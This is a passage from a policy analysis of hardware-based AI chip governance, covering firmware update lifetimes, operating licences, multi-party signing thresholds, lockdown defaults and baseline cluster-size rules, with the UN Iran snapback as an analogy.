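The approvers could prepare for a bad update by signing the repair in advance. Before releasing version 8, they might sign a copy of version 7 labelled version 9 and lock it away. They could then send it out within hours, without new negotiations. But anyone who obtained the spare file could use it to restore the old cap on any governed chip, so the file would be almost as sensitive as the signing keys.

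One precaution is to test version 8 on a few hundred chips before releasing it to the rest. Each chip has its own counter, so a fault would leave only the test chips stuck on version 8. The states would have to agree on whose chips go first, and during the test every other state would have a legitimate reason to stay on version 7.

None of these measures fully solves the problem. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed faulty updates among the failures that still needed study, and left open how to recover from one without compromising security.

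## Expiry of permissions and expiry of restrictions

Rollback protection can't make an owner install a new version, so designers add expiry dates. How an expiry date shifts power depends on whether a permission or a restriction expires.

A chip stops when its permission expires without renewal, but when a restriction expires without renewal, the chip no longer has to obey it. If the five approvers quarrel and sign nothing for a year, chips that run on expiring permissions all stop, while chips with expiring restrictions go back to looser rules. Expiring permissions therefore give power to the people who renew them, since they can shut chips down by doing nothing. Expiring restrictions take power away from those people, who must go on agreeing for a rule to stay in force.

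A law with a sunset clause is an expiring restriction, since it lapses unless the legislature votes for it again. The flexHEG designs use expiring permissions, because they are meant to bring every chip onto the latest rules. If a chip dropped its rules at expiry, an owner could escape rules they disliked by waiting.

### Update lifetimes and minimum-version licences

Aarne and Petrie put the expiry date in the update itself, and a clock on the device tracks it. They suggest about one month for the earliest firmware, so that approvers can quickly replace a version with bugs, and longer lifetimes, such as three months, once the firmware has become stable. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by the end of the lifetime, the chip goes into lockdown, a state in which it refuses all work until it receives a valid policy. (Some versions of the design fall back to a baseline ruleset instead.)

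Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the rules don't expire, but the chip regularly needs a new operating licence, which names the lowest firmware version that may run.

Suppose a chip is running version 7 under a licence that covers April to June and sets version 7 as the minimum. The approvers release version 8 in May. The owner can test it for a few weeks and keep using version 7 until the end of June. The next licence, for July to September, sets version 8 as the minimum, so from July the chip runs only if the owner has installed it.

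With update lifetimes, the approvers have to choose an end date for version 7 when they sign it, before they know when they will need version 8, whereas licences let them decide later. A licence also doesn't change the firmware, so if the rules stay the same for a year, the owner loads four short messages instead of four new versions, each of which might contain a fault that rollback protection would make hard to undo. Aarne and Petrie's design needs an additional kind of message to get the same benefit, the lifetime extension, which prolongs the current policy without changing its rules.

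### Earlier proposals for offline licensing

Researchers had proposed operating licences before flexHEG, mainly to enforce American export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, described a security module that would let a chip work only with a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. It compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A regulator could then act against an owner who had obtained chips illegally or refused a legally required inspection. A working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a similar scheme in the same month.

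Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, developed the idea into a design that might run on existing chips after a firmware update. Each licence contains the identity number of one chip, a number of clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor's work) and a serial number. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence that carries the regulator's signature and the chip's own identity number.
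2. It checks that the licence's serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used, so the owner can't use the same one twice.
3. It records the serial number and adds the licensed cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts the allowance down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

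The regulator acts by withholding licences. It can withhold them from chips that an inspector finds missing, and Petrie adds that it could delay licences more widely if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls its design a dead man's switch, after the device that stops a train when the driver lets go.

Offline licensing determines whether a chip may run at all, while flexHEG's minimum-version licence is meant to determine which rules the chip runs under. With either, the chip stops if nobody signs a new licence, so a group that only wanted to keep the rules current would also be able to shut the chip down by not signing.

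### How long an owner can ignore a new rule

If a permission lasts L days, an owner can ignore a new rule for at most L days, and for L/2 days on average if chips renew on staggered dates. With staggered renewal, a fraction 1 − t/L of the chips could still be running under the old rules t days after the new rule is issued. If permissions last 90 days, for example, two-thirds of the chips could still be under the old rules after a month.

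| Lifetime of the permission | Longest delay | Average delay | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | About 4 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About 12 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 365 |

The average is too optimistic if owners can choose when to renew. Negotiations among five states are unlikely to stay secret, and an owner who expected a stricter rule could renew every chip the day before it came out. If each lifetime starts on the day of renewal, that owner gets the full 90 days under the old rule. Giving every chip the same fixed end date would prevent this. But all the chips would then need renewal at the same time, and one late signature could stop every governed data centre at once.

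The delay matters because a large developer can do a lot of training during it. Suppose the approvers halve a cap of 10^26 FLOP. If each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP a second, a developer would need about 13,000 chips to complete one more run at the old cap within 90 days, or about 39,000 to complete it within 30 days. The shorter lifetime excludes some developers but not the largest, unless the new rule also applies to runs already under way when the chip updates.

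Shorter lifetimes also create more work. Petrie and Aarne point out that very frequent renewals would burden operators, and if each renewal needs several governments' signatures, those governments are burdened too. The amount of work depends heavily on the form of the licence. A minimum-version licence can be one file that serves every chip in the world. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of perhaps a thousand small circuits on a chip needs its own licence. The paper's estimate assumes a million chips and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day.

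Operators also need time to deal with breakdowns. The same paper suggests that licences should last for days, so that an operator who loses the connection to the licensing service can restore it, use a satellite link or have someone carry the files on a storage device. However, a chip can't distinguish a broken connection from one that its owner has unplugged, so an owner can also use any time allowed for repairs to ignore a new rule. An operator who collected a new 30-day licence every week would always have more than three weeks left. This would protect honest operators well, but an owner could still ignore a new rule for up to 30 days.

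### How a chip measures time

When permissions expire, a chip's owner has an incentive to slow or stop its clock. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor has its own real-time clock, which has to keep running when the data centre's power is off. Petrie and colleagues argued in their 2024 interim report that this would need little extra hardware, because the guarantee processor would already have a battery to preserve its secret keys and sensors to detect attacks, and both could also protect the clock.

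That brief design argument doesn't cover what the chip should do when the battery dies. If the clock resumes from the last time it stored, an owner could stretch a 90-day licence by draining the battery. A safer chip would not work until it received the correct time in a signed message. Because the owner might replay a saved message, the chip would also have to send out a random number and accept only a reply that included it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective", and secure timekeeping will need such examination.

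A cycle counter is an alternative to a clock. It measures how much the chip has run, so it doesn't need to keep going while the power is off. But an owner can save up permission by leaving the chip unused. A licence for 90 days' worth of cycles could last 270 days on a chip that runs one day in three. An owner could also load licences onto 10,000 chips and keep the chips switched off in reserve until the approvers introduced a rule the owner disliked. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this problem and suggest that owners might have to report their usage.

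Petrie's 2024 design partly prevents owners from stockpiling permissions, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off. Keeping the allowance would require memory that the chip could rewrite but its owner could not. The loss is inconvenient for honest owners, since restarting a chip for maintenance wastes the rest of its licence. Owners can also still save licences that the chip hasn't loaded yet. These licences have no end date, so an owner with ten of them could keep using the chip long after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that the regulator could ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before sending new ones.

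The chip also needs somewhere to record which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory isn't safe, because an owner could copy its contents and restore them later. Petrie proposes using spare one-time fuses, the kind that hold the version counter, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences of at least 18 days for the fuses to last five years, and a chip with 30 would need licences of about two months. The number of spare fuses may therefore prevent regulators from using short licences on some existing chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 fuses in each circuit, which designers could include in a new chip but can't add to an old one.

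That paper's main design doesn't need to record old licences, because each licence is tied to a random number that the circuit will almost certainly never generate again. Each circuit's allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

### Renewal without an internet connection

Some of the most sensitive data centres are air-gapped, meaning they are disconnected from outside networks. Someone can carry updates and licences in on a drive, but doing this every month or week would be tedious, and each drive brought into a secure building is a small risk. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Licences could then arrive continuously, and no data could leave by the same path. This would let air-gapped sites use licences with much shorter lifetimes.

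A data diode works only if the chip doesn't have to send anything back. A minimum-version licence that relies on a real-time clock meets this condition, because the same file serves every chip. Petrie's 2024 licences nearly meet it, since the owner can collect the chips' identity numbers once and email them to the regulator. The scheme in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* doesn't, because the chips have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and the paper acknowledges that operators of air-gapped sites may worry about what else the data could contain.

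Usage reports cause the same difficulty. Replacing the real-time clock with a cycle counter removes the need for a clock battery, but owners then have to provide evidence that they aren't saving up cycles, and that evidence has to leave the site. An operator could inspect it first, which is easier for a short usage report than for a block of random numbers. For air-gapped sites, the real-time clock seems the better choice if engineers can make it secure.

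### Who sets the lifetime

Petrie and colleagues wanted approvers to be able to shorten or lengthen the interval between updates, and Aarne and Petrie expect that approvers may need to shorten it if AI starts to develop faster.

A 90-day lifetime doesn't guarantee owners 90 days' notice. Suppose the approvers sign version 8, which keeps the same training rules but has a one-day lifetime. Owners can delay installing it until version 7 expires, at most 90 days later. After that, they need a new signature every day, and the approvers can stop all their chips within 24 hours by withholding one.

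A built-in minimum lifetime would prevent this. For example, the chip could reject any update or licence valid for less than 30 days. The minimum has to cover licences as well as updates, because otherwise the approvers could leave the update's lifetime alone and introduce daily licences. It also has to be in a part of the firmware that ordinary updates can't rewrite.

If the approvers stopped signing, a 30-day minimum would give owners who had renewed recently up to a month to negotiate, go to court or move essential work to other chips. An owner whose permission had two days left would get only those two days, so owners would have good reason to renew early and often. But the approvers could no longer act quickly. If they discovered a serious flaw in the code that counts FLOP, some owners could exploit it for another month. Aarne and Petrie want short lifetimes for new firmware for this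 reason. As a compromise, the minimum could start at a few days and rise to 30 on a fixed schedule, after early bugs have had time to appear.

### What a sunset on restrictions would involve

A sunset would apply to each restriction separately. Suppose a chip leaves the factory with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and version 8 halves it for one year. When the year ends, the chip returns to the original cap unless the approvers have signed a renewal. The chip would also reject any new restriction with an end date more than a year away, so the approvers couldn't avoid the sunset by choosing a distant date.

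A sunset differs from Aarne and Petrie's update lifetimes, although both require the approvers to sign again at regular intervals. Under update lifetimes, a state that dislikes the halved cap gains little by refusing to sign the renewal, because its refusal would help to stop everyone's chips, including its own. Under a sunset, its refusal would help to restore the old cap. One state could end the restriction for everybody if all five must sign a renewal, but it would take three refusals if only three must sign.

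More cautious states would probably object to a sunset on restrictions. When every approver has a veto, the state least worried about AI already decides which new restrictions take effect, and a sunset would let it decide which ones stay in effect. Developers would also know when a cap was due to lapse, and could have their data and chips ready by then.

A more basic problem with a simple sunset is that the owner controls what reaches the chip. Suppose the approvers renew the halved cap, but an owner who prefers the old one never installs the renewal. The chip can't distinguish this from the approvers letting the restriction lapse. If the chip drops the restriction when no renewal arrives, any owner can escape it by discarding the renewal. If it stops working instead, the approvers can again shut chips down by doing nothing.

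Designers could reduce the problem by combining a sunset with an operating licence. The chip would need a new licence every month, and each licence would include the latest renewal of every restriction, so owners couldn't discard a renewal without losing the licence. If the approvers failed to agree on a renewal, the chip could lift the restriction on its end date, but only if licences kept arriving during the dispute. Without them, all the chips would stop. The arrangement would therefore protect owners from rules that had lost support, but not from approvers who withheld licences as well as renewals.

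If restrictions expire as well as permissions, the chip needs a clock that its owner can neither slow down nor speed up, because an owner waiting for a restriction to end wants the clock to run fast. A cycle counter would make restrictions last longer on chips that their owners seldom use, which is unfair to those owners but doesn't help anyone escape a rule.

Some parts of an update should be permanent. If version 8 corrects a mistake that made the chip undercount FLOP, some workloads that used to pass will now exceed the cap. A chip that treated the correction as a restriction would let it expire a year later and bring back the mistake. A sunset could apply only to settings, such as the size of the cap, and leave corrections to the code permanent. The approvers could then avoid the sunset by writing a lower cap into the code, so the chip would also need a way to prevent this.

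Sunsets are simplest to use for owners' voluntary commitments. A company or a state might commit its chips to a lower cap for one year in exchange for a similar commitment from a rival. Each side could read the end date in the other's attestations and decide in advance whether to renew its own commitment, and neither would have to force the other to renew. The chips would keep working even if neither side renewed.

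## Who can renew a policy and who can refuse

When permissions expire, any approver whose signature is required can block their renewal. In the strictest setting for treaties, all approvers must sign each new policy. Suppose five states sign version 7, which caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and lasts 90 days, and then disagree about version 8. If one of them still refuses to sign on day 90, every governed chip goes into lockdown, including those whose owners have followed every rule.

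A state could deliberately block a renewal. Aarne and Petrie warn that expiry could make the system unstable and let an approver extract excessive concessions for its signature. These demands need not concern AI. For example, a government could refuse to sign until it got lower tariffs, and pressure on the other approvers would grow as the expiry date approached.

Refusing to renew a policy would also stop the refuser's own chips, which makes a threat to refuse less believable. But a lockdown would do much less harm to a state with few governed chips, or with a large stock of older chips that have no guarantee processor. Such a state could tolerate a lockdown that its rivals couldn't.

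### Lifetime extensions

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to make it easier to keep the current rules than to change them. All approvers must still sign a new ruleset, but only a fraction of them, such as a majority, need to sign to extend the current version's lifetime. Petrie and Aarne allude to something similar when they write that k of n parties could approve an update "(or lack of update)". In the example, three of the five states could extend version 7 for another 90 days while the talks continued.

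Extensions also change which state has more bargaining power in those talks. If a policy can't be extended, failure to agree leads to a lockdown, so the state that minds a lockdown least has the advantage. Extensions shift that advantage to the state that likes the old rules best, because those rules continue if the talks fail. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state that is content with the cap of 10^26 can veto version 8 and keep version 7 running for as long as it likes. The more cautious states can then no longer use the threat of a lockdown to get it to agree to a lower cap.

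A separate procedure for extending a policy's expiry date is useful only if it requires fewer signatures than issuing a new policy. If three of five approvers can change the rules, the same three can sign a new version with identical rules and a later expiry date, whatever the threshold for extensions.

### Why the two numbers add up to n + 1

If an extension needs signatures from m of n approvers, any m of them can extend the old rules, and they can do so in secret, for their own chips only. An extension, like an update, fails if at least n − m + 1 approvers refuse, because fewer than m are then left to sign.

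The number who can extend in secret plus the number who can block is therefore

m + (n − m + 1) = n + 1

whatever the value of m. Raising m by one means that a secret extension takes one more conspirator and a blockade takes one fewer.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures to extend (m) | Enough to extend in secret | Enough to block an extension | Can a group that extends in secret also lock out the rest? |
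|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Nobody is left out |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Nobody is left out |

The last column matters because a group that can renew only its own chips no longer faces the main deterrent against hostage-taking. If m is more than half of n, a group of m can sign an extension, load it onto its own chips and keep the file from everyone else, who are too few to sign their own. The group's chips then keep running while the others stop. If m is half of n or less, the approvers left out can sign an extension for themselves.

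Aarne and Petrie worry about small groups of approvers. If the approvers are three major blocs and a policy needs approval from two, any two can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome this leverage, because it could force reluctant approvers to share the benefits of AI more equally or accept stricter safety rules.

Having more approvers makes both abuses harder, but only if the approvers are independent. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, either abuse takes five approvers, compared with three when there are five approvers and a threshold of three. If three of five states always act together, a threshold of three lets their alliance approve a policy on its own, as a threshold of one would let a single state do.

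A chip can't tell a deliberate refusal from a signature that is missing because a government is in the middle of a coup or a war, or has lost its key. If an extension needs signatures from m of n approvers, it can still go through with up to n − m of them silent, so a threshold of three out of five tolerates two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists unresponsive signatories among the major open questions about a related idea, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. It rates that idea "speculative" and notes that nobody has built a prototype.

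### Signing the new rules and extending the old ones

Secret extensions are most useful to a state that has publicly agreed to something stricter. Suppose one signature is enough to extend a policy, and new evidence of danger persuades all five states to sign version 8, which halves the cap to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. One of them then secretly signs an extension of version 7 and carries it to a few of its own data centres. The chips there never receive version 8, so their counters stay at 7 and rollback protection does not block the extension.

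Expiry was supposed to prevent this by limiting how long an owner could ignore a new rule. An approver that can extend the old rules on its own can avoid that limit by signing another extension every 90 days, so it has to hide far fewer chips. A run at the old cap needs about 13,000 chips to finish within 90 days, but only about 3,200 to finish within a year.

A built-in maximum, such as one year of extensions for any one version, would limit the cheating. But if the approvers still disagreed when that year ended, they would again face the original problem of a lockdown.

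Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies for double signing and suggest that designers could combine them. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, so that a cheating state needs accomplices. As the table shows, this also makes extensions easier to block. With three approvers, requiring two signatures instead of one means that two refusals can block an extension, rather than three.

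Attestation is another remedy, since rollback protection would stop a chip that had attested to version 8 from returning to version 7. (How a rival could trust such attestations is a separate question.) But attestation can't cover chips that a state falsely claims to have lost. Hiding 3,200 chips this way is much easier than hiding 13,000, so attestation has to be most complete when extensions are easiest to get.

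The most ambitious remedy is for each approver to keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and keep a record. After signing version 8, the processor would refuse to sign an extension of version 7. If a state had extended version 7 first, its processor would refuse to sign a version 8 that overlapped with the extension, and the other approvers would want to know why the signature was late. If a state's public signatures skipped from number 40 to number 42, the others could also ask what number 41 was.

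Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and some of them look hard. The scheme works only if no copy of the key exists outside the device, but if a fire destroyed a state's only device, nobody could pass a rule that needs every signature. A backup device would have its own count, and the two could sign conflicting messages unless they stayed synchronised. The state that owns the device also has the most reason to break into it, and has unlimited time and privacy to try. Honest approvers would sometimes want to do what the device forbids. If version 8 turned out to be faulty, they might want to extend version 7 for owners who hadn't yet switched.

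### An approver that has escaped its own rules

A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could use its veto to keep the other states bound by them, and expiry would let it stop their chips altogether. If it refuses to sign version 8 and there are no extensions, the other four states' chips stop when version 7 expires, while its own keep running because they no longer obey the expiry date. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous. A state is normally discouraged from refusing because its own chips would stop too, but this state's chips are unaffected, so refusing adds to its advantage.

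Extensions solve part of this problem. If an extension needs at most four of the five signatures, the four honest states can keep their chips running without the fifth. If the cheating state has an ally among the approvers, the threshold has to be three or lower. In general, if c of the n approvers collude to refuse, the others can approve an extension only if the number of signatures required, m, is at most n − c.

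The four states are still at a disadvantage, because their chips are bound by the cap of 10^26 FLOP and the cheating state's chips aren't. They can't raise the cap without the fifth signature. They could try to break their own chips' protections or build chips without guarantee processors, but both would take time. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based only on verification would probably be more stable, since a state that catches another cheating can drop its own restraint at once.

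Their rough model of a race between two blocs gives a sense of how much the ability to lock out rivals would add to the incentive to cheat. They assume that each bloc values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that the first to break an agreement wins at most 75% of the time. Both blocs would then have reason to keep the agreement if they saw at least a 10% chance that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe. A simplified version, in which losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, gives a threshold of 11%. If the cheating bloc could also shut down its rival's chips and be sure of winning, the threshold would rise to 33%. The inputs are guesses, but a bloc that saw a 20% chance of catastrophe would keep the agreement if it couldn't shut down its rival's chips and break it if it could.

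Blocking renewals can do more harm than secretly extending a policy, which is a reason to set m low. A state that secretly extends version 7 gains an unfair lead, but its chips still obey rules that all five states accepted a few months earlier. A state that can block every renewal can stop the other states' chips completely. With five approvers, a threshold of two seems reasonable, since blocking renewal would take four of them and two cheating states couldn't lock out the other three. The argument is weaker if version 8 responds to an emergency, because a few more months under the old rules could then be the main danger.

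### The case for keeping the veto

All of this assumes a lockdown is a failure, but some people think the power to cause one is the main reason to build governed chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes expiring licences as a "controllable pause button". If risks had risen or developers were ignoring safety protocols, a national regulator or treaty body could refuse to renew the licences and so halt large-scale AI development, even with the chips already in use.

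Aarne and Petrie describe a multilateral version of the argument without endorsing it. If every approver can stop renewals, AI development continues only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. One could see that as a fair requirement for a technology that might endanger everyone, including people in countries that aren't developing it. On this view, a lifetime extension is a loophole because it lets frontier work continue after a stakeholder has withdrawn consent.

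The argument is much stronger for research than for other uses of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares multi-party approval of training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. If one of the two officers refuses, no missile is launched and nothing changes. Delaying a training run has a similar effect. But if a hospital's software runs on governed chips, a missing signature takes away a service that people already depend on.

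Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest separating the chips used for AI research and development from those that run finished models, particularly in critical systems. The veto would apply to the research chips. The other chips would keep working under a baseline ruleset that prevented research use, so extensions would be less necessary. The separation may be hard to maintain, because developers also run finished models in their research, for example to generate training data.

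Even with that separation, a state can withhold its signature whether it fears a catastrophe or wants to slow a competitor. The veto is also most useful to a state that has escaped the rules itself, since that state could halt everyone else's frontier research and continue its own. Supporting a veto therefore requires more confidence in the chips' physical security than supporting extensions does, and no existing enclosure seems secure enough against a major state to justify a veto.

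### A rule of this kind at the United Nations

The UN Security Council has already adopted a rule under which an arrangement ends unless enough members vote to keep it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Ordinarily, restoring the sanctions would take a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Under Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015), any state in the deal can notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council must then vote on whether to continue the relief. If it doesn't adopt a resolution to do so, for example because a permanent member vetoes it, the old sanctions return 30 days after the notification.

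Under this provision, known as the snapback, a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. In the table's terms, one permanent member's refusal was enough to stop a renewal. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days of the notification, the Council's president had to propose one.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025. South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September, four of the fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, so the draft failed without a veto (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the existing terms by six months, the equivalent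 of a lifetime extension, and that failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The three European states also used the deadline to bargain. They had offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the Russian representative called this "clumsy blackmail". Supporters of the snapback thought the mechanism was working as intended. Any refusal to renew a chip policy would probably lead to the same disagreement, because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the refusal was made on principle or for gain.

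Chips couldn't copy the snapback exactly. The sanctions relief continued for years without renewal, and the question of renewing it arose only when someone complained. On a governed chip, a complaint would be a stop message, which the owner could block. Chip policies therefore have to be renewed on a schedule, even when nobody has a complaint, and each renewal date gives every approver another chance to make demands.

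Russia and China have never accepted that the snapback took effect. They argue that the United States gave up any right to trigger it by leaving the deal in 2018, and that the Europeans lost theirs by breaking the deal's terms, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. States can dispute for years who still has the right to refuse. A chip would settle the question immediately by counting signatures, so a state that had broken the agreement would keep its full power to refuse.

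The dispute has also shown that it matters which parts of an arrangement need renewal. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have extended for a year the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that eleven members voted for it. The British ambassador said that the sanctions remained fully in force, but the committee that oversees them has no chair and can't do any work. Russia and China had been unable to keep the sanctions from returning, but they could still stop the monitoring because it needed a vote to continue. Governed chips would have similar dependencies, such as a registry of chips or a service that checks attestations. If those needed unanimous renewal, one approver could leave the rules in force on every chip and still prevent anyone from finding out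 who was breaking them.

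## What a chip does when its policy has expired

If the approvers can't agree on a renewal, or an agreed renewal never reaches a data centre, the chips there come to the end date without a valid policy. Designers have to decide in advance what the chips will do then. There are four possible defaults:

| Default | What the chip runs after the end date | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Nothing, until it receives a valid policy | An approver that withholds its signature |
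| Baseline ruleset | Only work that a fixed minimum set of rules permits | An approver that wants to stop large-scale work, or an owner who finds a flaw in the baseline |
| Last valid policy | Everything it ran the day before | An owner who prefers the old rules and never updates |
| No rules | Anything | Any owner willing to wait |

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a chip locks down when its policy expires. If the chip instead continues under its last valid policy, updates become voluntary, because the owner loses nothing by ignoring them. Petrie and colleagues come close to this in their 2025 overview, which favours chips with no forced updates.

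Letting a chip run without rules after its policy expires makes sense mainly when the policy is a voluntary commitment by the chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each party renew its commitment some time before it ends, so that a party planning to drop out has to give the others some warning.

### Safe for whom?

An electric door lock can be fail-safe, opening when the power fails so that people can escape a fire, or fail-secure, staying locked so that a burglar can't get in by cutting a wire. Engineers generally use "fail-safe" the same way, for a machine whose failures leave it in a harmless state. On many trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train.

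In computer security, a fail-safe default usually means denying access unless a rule explicitly grants it. One reason is that people notice wrongful refusals and complain, but a system may wrongly grant access for years without anyone noticing.

Lockdown is fail-safe in the security sense, but it could still do harm. It may be harmless if the chip was training a model, but not if it was running one that doctors were using. The security argument also assumes that someone will correct a wrongful refusal. On an office network, an administrator has the job of helping staff get back to work, but the owner of a locked chip has to appeal to the approvers, who may have caused the lockdown on purpose.

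A state that relies on a newly lowered cap would think it safe for expired chips to lock down and dangerous for them to keep running under their last valid policy, because its rivals could then keep the old cap by never updating. Most owners would take the opposite view. The baseline ruleset is a compromise that stops work on a scale that might be dangerous and permits the rest.

### The small-cluster rule

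The simplest baseline has a single rule, which limits how many chips can work closely together. Petrie and colleagues sketched it in their 2024 interim report, building on a proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data, so a limit on fast connections also limits training. It would work as follows:

1. Each chip starts with only a very slow connection to other chips, so it can do little beyond work that fits on one chip.
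2. An owner who wants a cluster gives a set of chips a list of its members.
3. The chips check with each other that they all hold the same list, and that their combined speed, in FLOP per second, is below the limit.
4. They open fast encrypted links to the chips on the list. Traffic to any other device stays slow.

Two changes would make the rule less inconvenient. Chips could send out backups at full speed if they encrypted them so that only the same cluster could read them. The limit on outside traffic could also be an average over several days. A limit that averaged 10 megabytes per second over a week would let an owner load 6 terabytes in an hour if the cluster exchanged almost nothing with the outside for the rest of the week.

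The same limit would make it hard to combine small clusters into a large one. Suppose several clusters train copies of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. One full set of changes takes up 2 terabytes, and a cluster would need more than two days to send it at 10 megabytes per second. The clusters could combine their results fewer than 40 times in 90 days, whereas chips within a cluster normally combine theirs many times an hour.

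Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would use about 3% of its computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce this.

The chips also need each other's public keys to set up the links. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to get them. The chips can ask an outside governance system, which may approve or refuse the cluster, or they can look the keys up in a table stored on the device. Only the table suits a baseline, because an outside system could prevent any cluster from forming by not answering. Someone, usually the manufacturer, has to compile the table, and a chip missing from it couldn't join any cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

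### How small is small enough?

The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues suggests two ways to set the limit. Designers could start from the size of training run they consider dangerous, and keep clusters so small that nobody could practically carry out such a run on many of them at once. Alternatively, they could start from the speed of cluster that anyone can already build from chips without a guarantee processor, because a stricter limit on governed chips would prevent very little. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend leaving small-scale work alone, since people with bad intentions could almost always find some unrestricted computing power.

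Suppose the limit is 2.56 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 256 chips that each sustain 10^15. One such cluster would need about 12 years to reach the cap of 10^26 FLOP. But an owner with 50 such clusters would have enough chips to reach it in 90 days, so the rule depends heavily on the links between clusters being slow. If researchers find ways to train with much less communication, the rule will weaken.

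Developers could also train many separate models, each for a different kind of input, and send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues say governed chips would have no straightforward way to detect this, because the models hardly communicate. They expect a system of smaller models to be less capable, which would limit what a developer gains.

Petrie and Aarne mention another kind of baseline, which slows the chip down. This seems worse targeted, because at a tenth of normal speed, 130,000 chips could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, while a hospital with 16 chips would wait ten times as long for every result. They add that the right level is hard to choose for any baseline, because a generous one leaves the approvers little to govern and a very strict one gives owners almost no protection.

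A permanent limit also becomes more generous as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After five years, 256 chips could do what 8,192 could do at the start. A single cluster could then match a run that once took 10^26 FLOP in less than five months, instead of 12 years. (Faster chips cause less trouble, because a limit on FLOP per second simply allows fewer of them in each cluster.)

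To allow for those five years in advance, designers would have to set the limit at 8 chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to run a trillion-parameter model, even at one byte per parameter. Petrie and colleagues recommend a conservative limit because of algorithmic progress, but that would exclude many of the harmless uses the baseline is meant to protect. Aarne and Petrie point out that older chips outside the system would cause the same problem with any fixed threshold.

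### Workloads that nobody can later forbid

A baseline could also permit particular workloads on large clusters if authorities have signed them as safe. Petrie and colleagues give as examples commonly used simulations and a specific model run with specific safeguards. The signature could cover a hash of the model and its code, so the chip would recognise an approved workload and reject a modified copy. The approval would have to be permanent, because if the approvers could withdraw it, owners would depend on them again.

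A permanent approval is risky because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. Petrie and colleagues therefore think designers need to choose very carefully who can sign approvals. A state that could approve workloads alone might sign its own training runs as safe and escape the international rules.

Making an approval permanent is also difficult. An update can replace the list of approvers. If the chip then stopped recognising former approvers' signatures, the new approvers could cancel every old approval by changing the list. If it kept recognising them, anyone who stole a retired key could approve a new workload. The chip could avoid both problems by storing the hashes of approved workloads in protected memory, but owners would have to load each approval before the list changed.

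Petrie and colleagues note that if the approvers signed most popular models, most chips that run finished models could operate without a licence. Owners would apply for one only to develop new models or do other general computing. This would greatly reduce the approvers' power over ordinary users, but any work too large for a small cluster would be limited to the approved versions. A company could run its approved model indefinitely but would need a new signature for a corrected version.

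### What the baseline takes from the signers

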